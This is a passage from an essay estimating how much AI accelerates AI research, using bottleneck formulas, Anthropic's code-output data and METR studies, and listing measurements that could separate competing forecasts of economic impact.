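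2. Researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If the two matter equally, the speed-up from labor alone has to be the square of the total, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, so researchers need a growing speed-up just to keep up the faster pace. Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

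By the bottleneck formula, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do 90 percent of researchers' work if tasks can't substitute for one another, or 68 percent if σ is one half. Anthropic's policy has a second threshold, for a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company says its Mythos 5.2 model doesn't seem close to meeting it. If Cotra is roughly right, AI has had a large effect on at least one industry without matching the people who work in it.

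The speed-up could be smaller. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and code and other work each count for half of research output, the speed-up is the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa finds that this result hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. But AI writes longer code. If it uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the speed-up falls to about 2. Researchers may also be writing code that is barely worth having, because it takes so little effort.

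Kwa calculates that code output at Anthropic could at most have doubled if code and other research were perfect complements and researchers divided their time sensibly. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5 there, twice what Demirer, Musolff and Yang found among developers on GitHub. Either research has weaker bottlenecks than ordinary software development, or much of Anthropic's extra code is not very useful.

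The evidence from Anthropic only partly supports the argument about cheap AI. In April the company said the acceleration was concentrated in engineering, not in research judgment. So AI may be doing the work it is good at while people keep the rest, as the rival hypothesis predicts. Nothing public shows how often Anthropic uses AI for steps that its researchers would do better.

#### Could it compound?

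Better models speed up the research that produces better models. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation of this feedback gives AI far beyond human ability within a year. Limited computing power for experiments, harder problems and work that people still have to do could all slow progress. But computing power is also growing, and Kwa notes that if it triples every year, that alone multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 a year.

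If AI that can't yet replace AI researchers speeds up their work, the drop-in worker arrives sooner, but hospitals, insurers and law firms don't reorganize any faster. The more imperfect AI speeds up AI research, the less time it has to change other firms before better AI replaces it. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be right about the pace of reorganization for several years, with little change in GDP, and Aschenbrenner could still be right about what comes next.

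### What would change a forecast

Several measurements could separate these views better than another benchmark of what AI can do:

- How long people spend checking each piece of finished AI work, and how many mistakes get through. If checking time falls and mistakes don't rise, the ceiling in the table above lifts for the whole economy. If firms just stop checking, as the company with the twofold target partly did, the mistakes will show whether they were right to.
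- The share of national income that goes to AI and the computers that run it. If weak links dominate, it should stay small as AI gets cheaper, as it did for information technology. A share that keeps rising while prices fall would mean that AI can replace other inputs more easily than Jones and Tonetti assume.
- How AI researchers divide their time. In Kwa's model, an eightfold rise in code means that researchers now spend 17 percent of their time coding if σ is 0.5, half of it if σ is 1, and 83 percent if σ is 2. AI companies could settle much of this disagreement with a time survey.
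- How fast AI companies and outsiders make discoveries. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records are harder to inflate than lines of code.
- What the first expert-level work in a field costs compared with the expert. If it costs more, Greenblatt's order is right for that field and AI will go to the most valuable uses first. If cheap but worse AI is already widespread there, Finnveden's is.
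- What happens to people after AI takes over part of their work. If they move to the remaining tasks within months, the gains will be near the frictionless rows of the table. If many leave work or wait years for another job, the gains will be much smaller.

Controlled experiments on productivity would help too, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its comparison of developers with and without AI had become unreliable, largely because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. It suspects that those who refuse gain the most from AI, so the experiment would understate the effect.

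Survey estimates also depend on whether workers are asked about speed or value. In a later survey by METR (2026), technical workers said that AI had made them about three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. An experiment could instead randomly give some teams the newest model and others last year's, with the same freedom to reorganize. Few developers would refuse to take part, and the results would show how much of the gain comes from better AI and how much from firms learning to use what they have.
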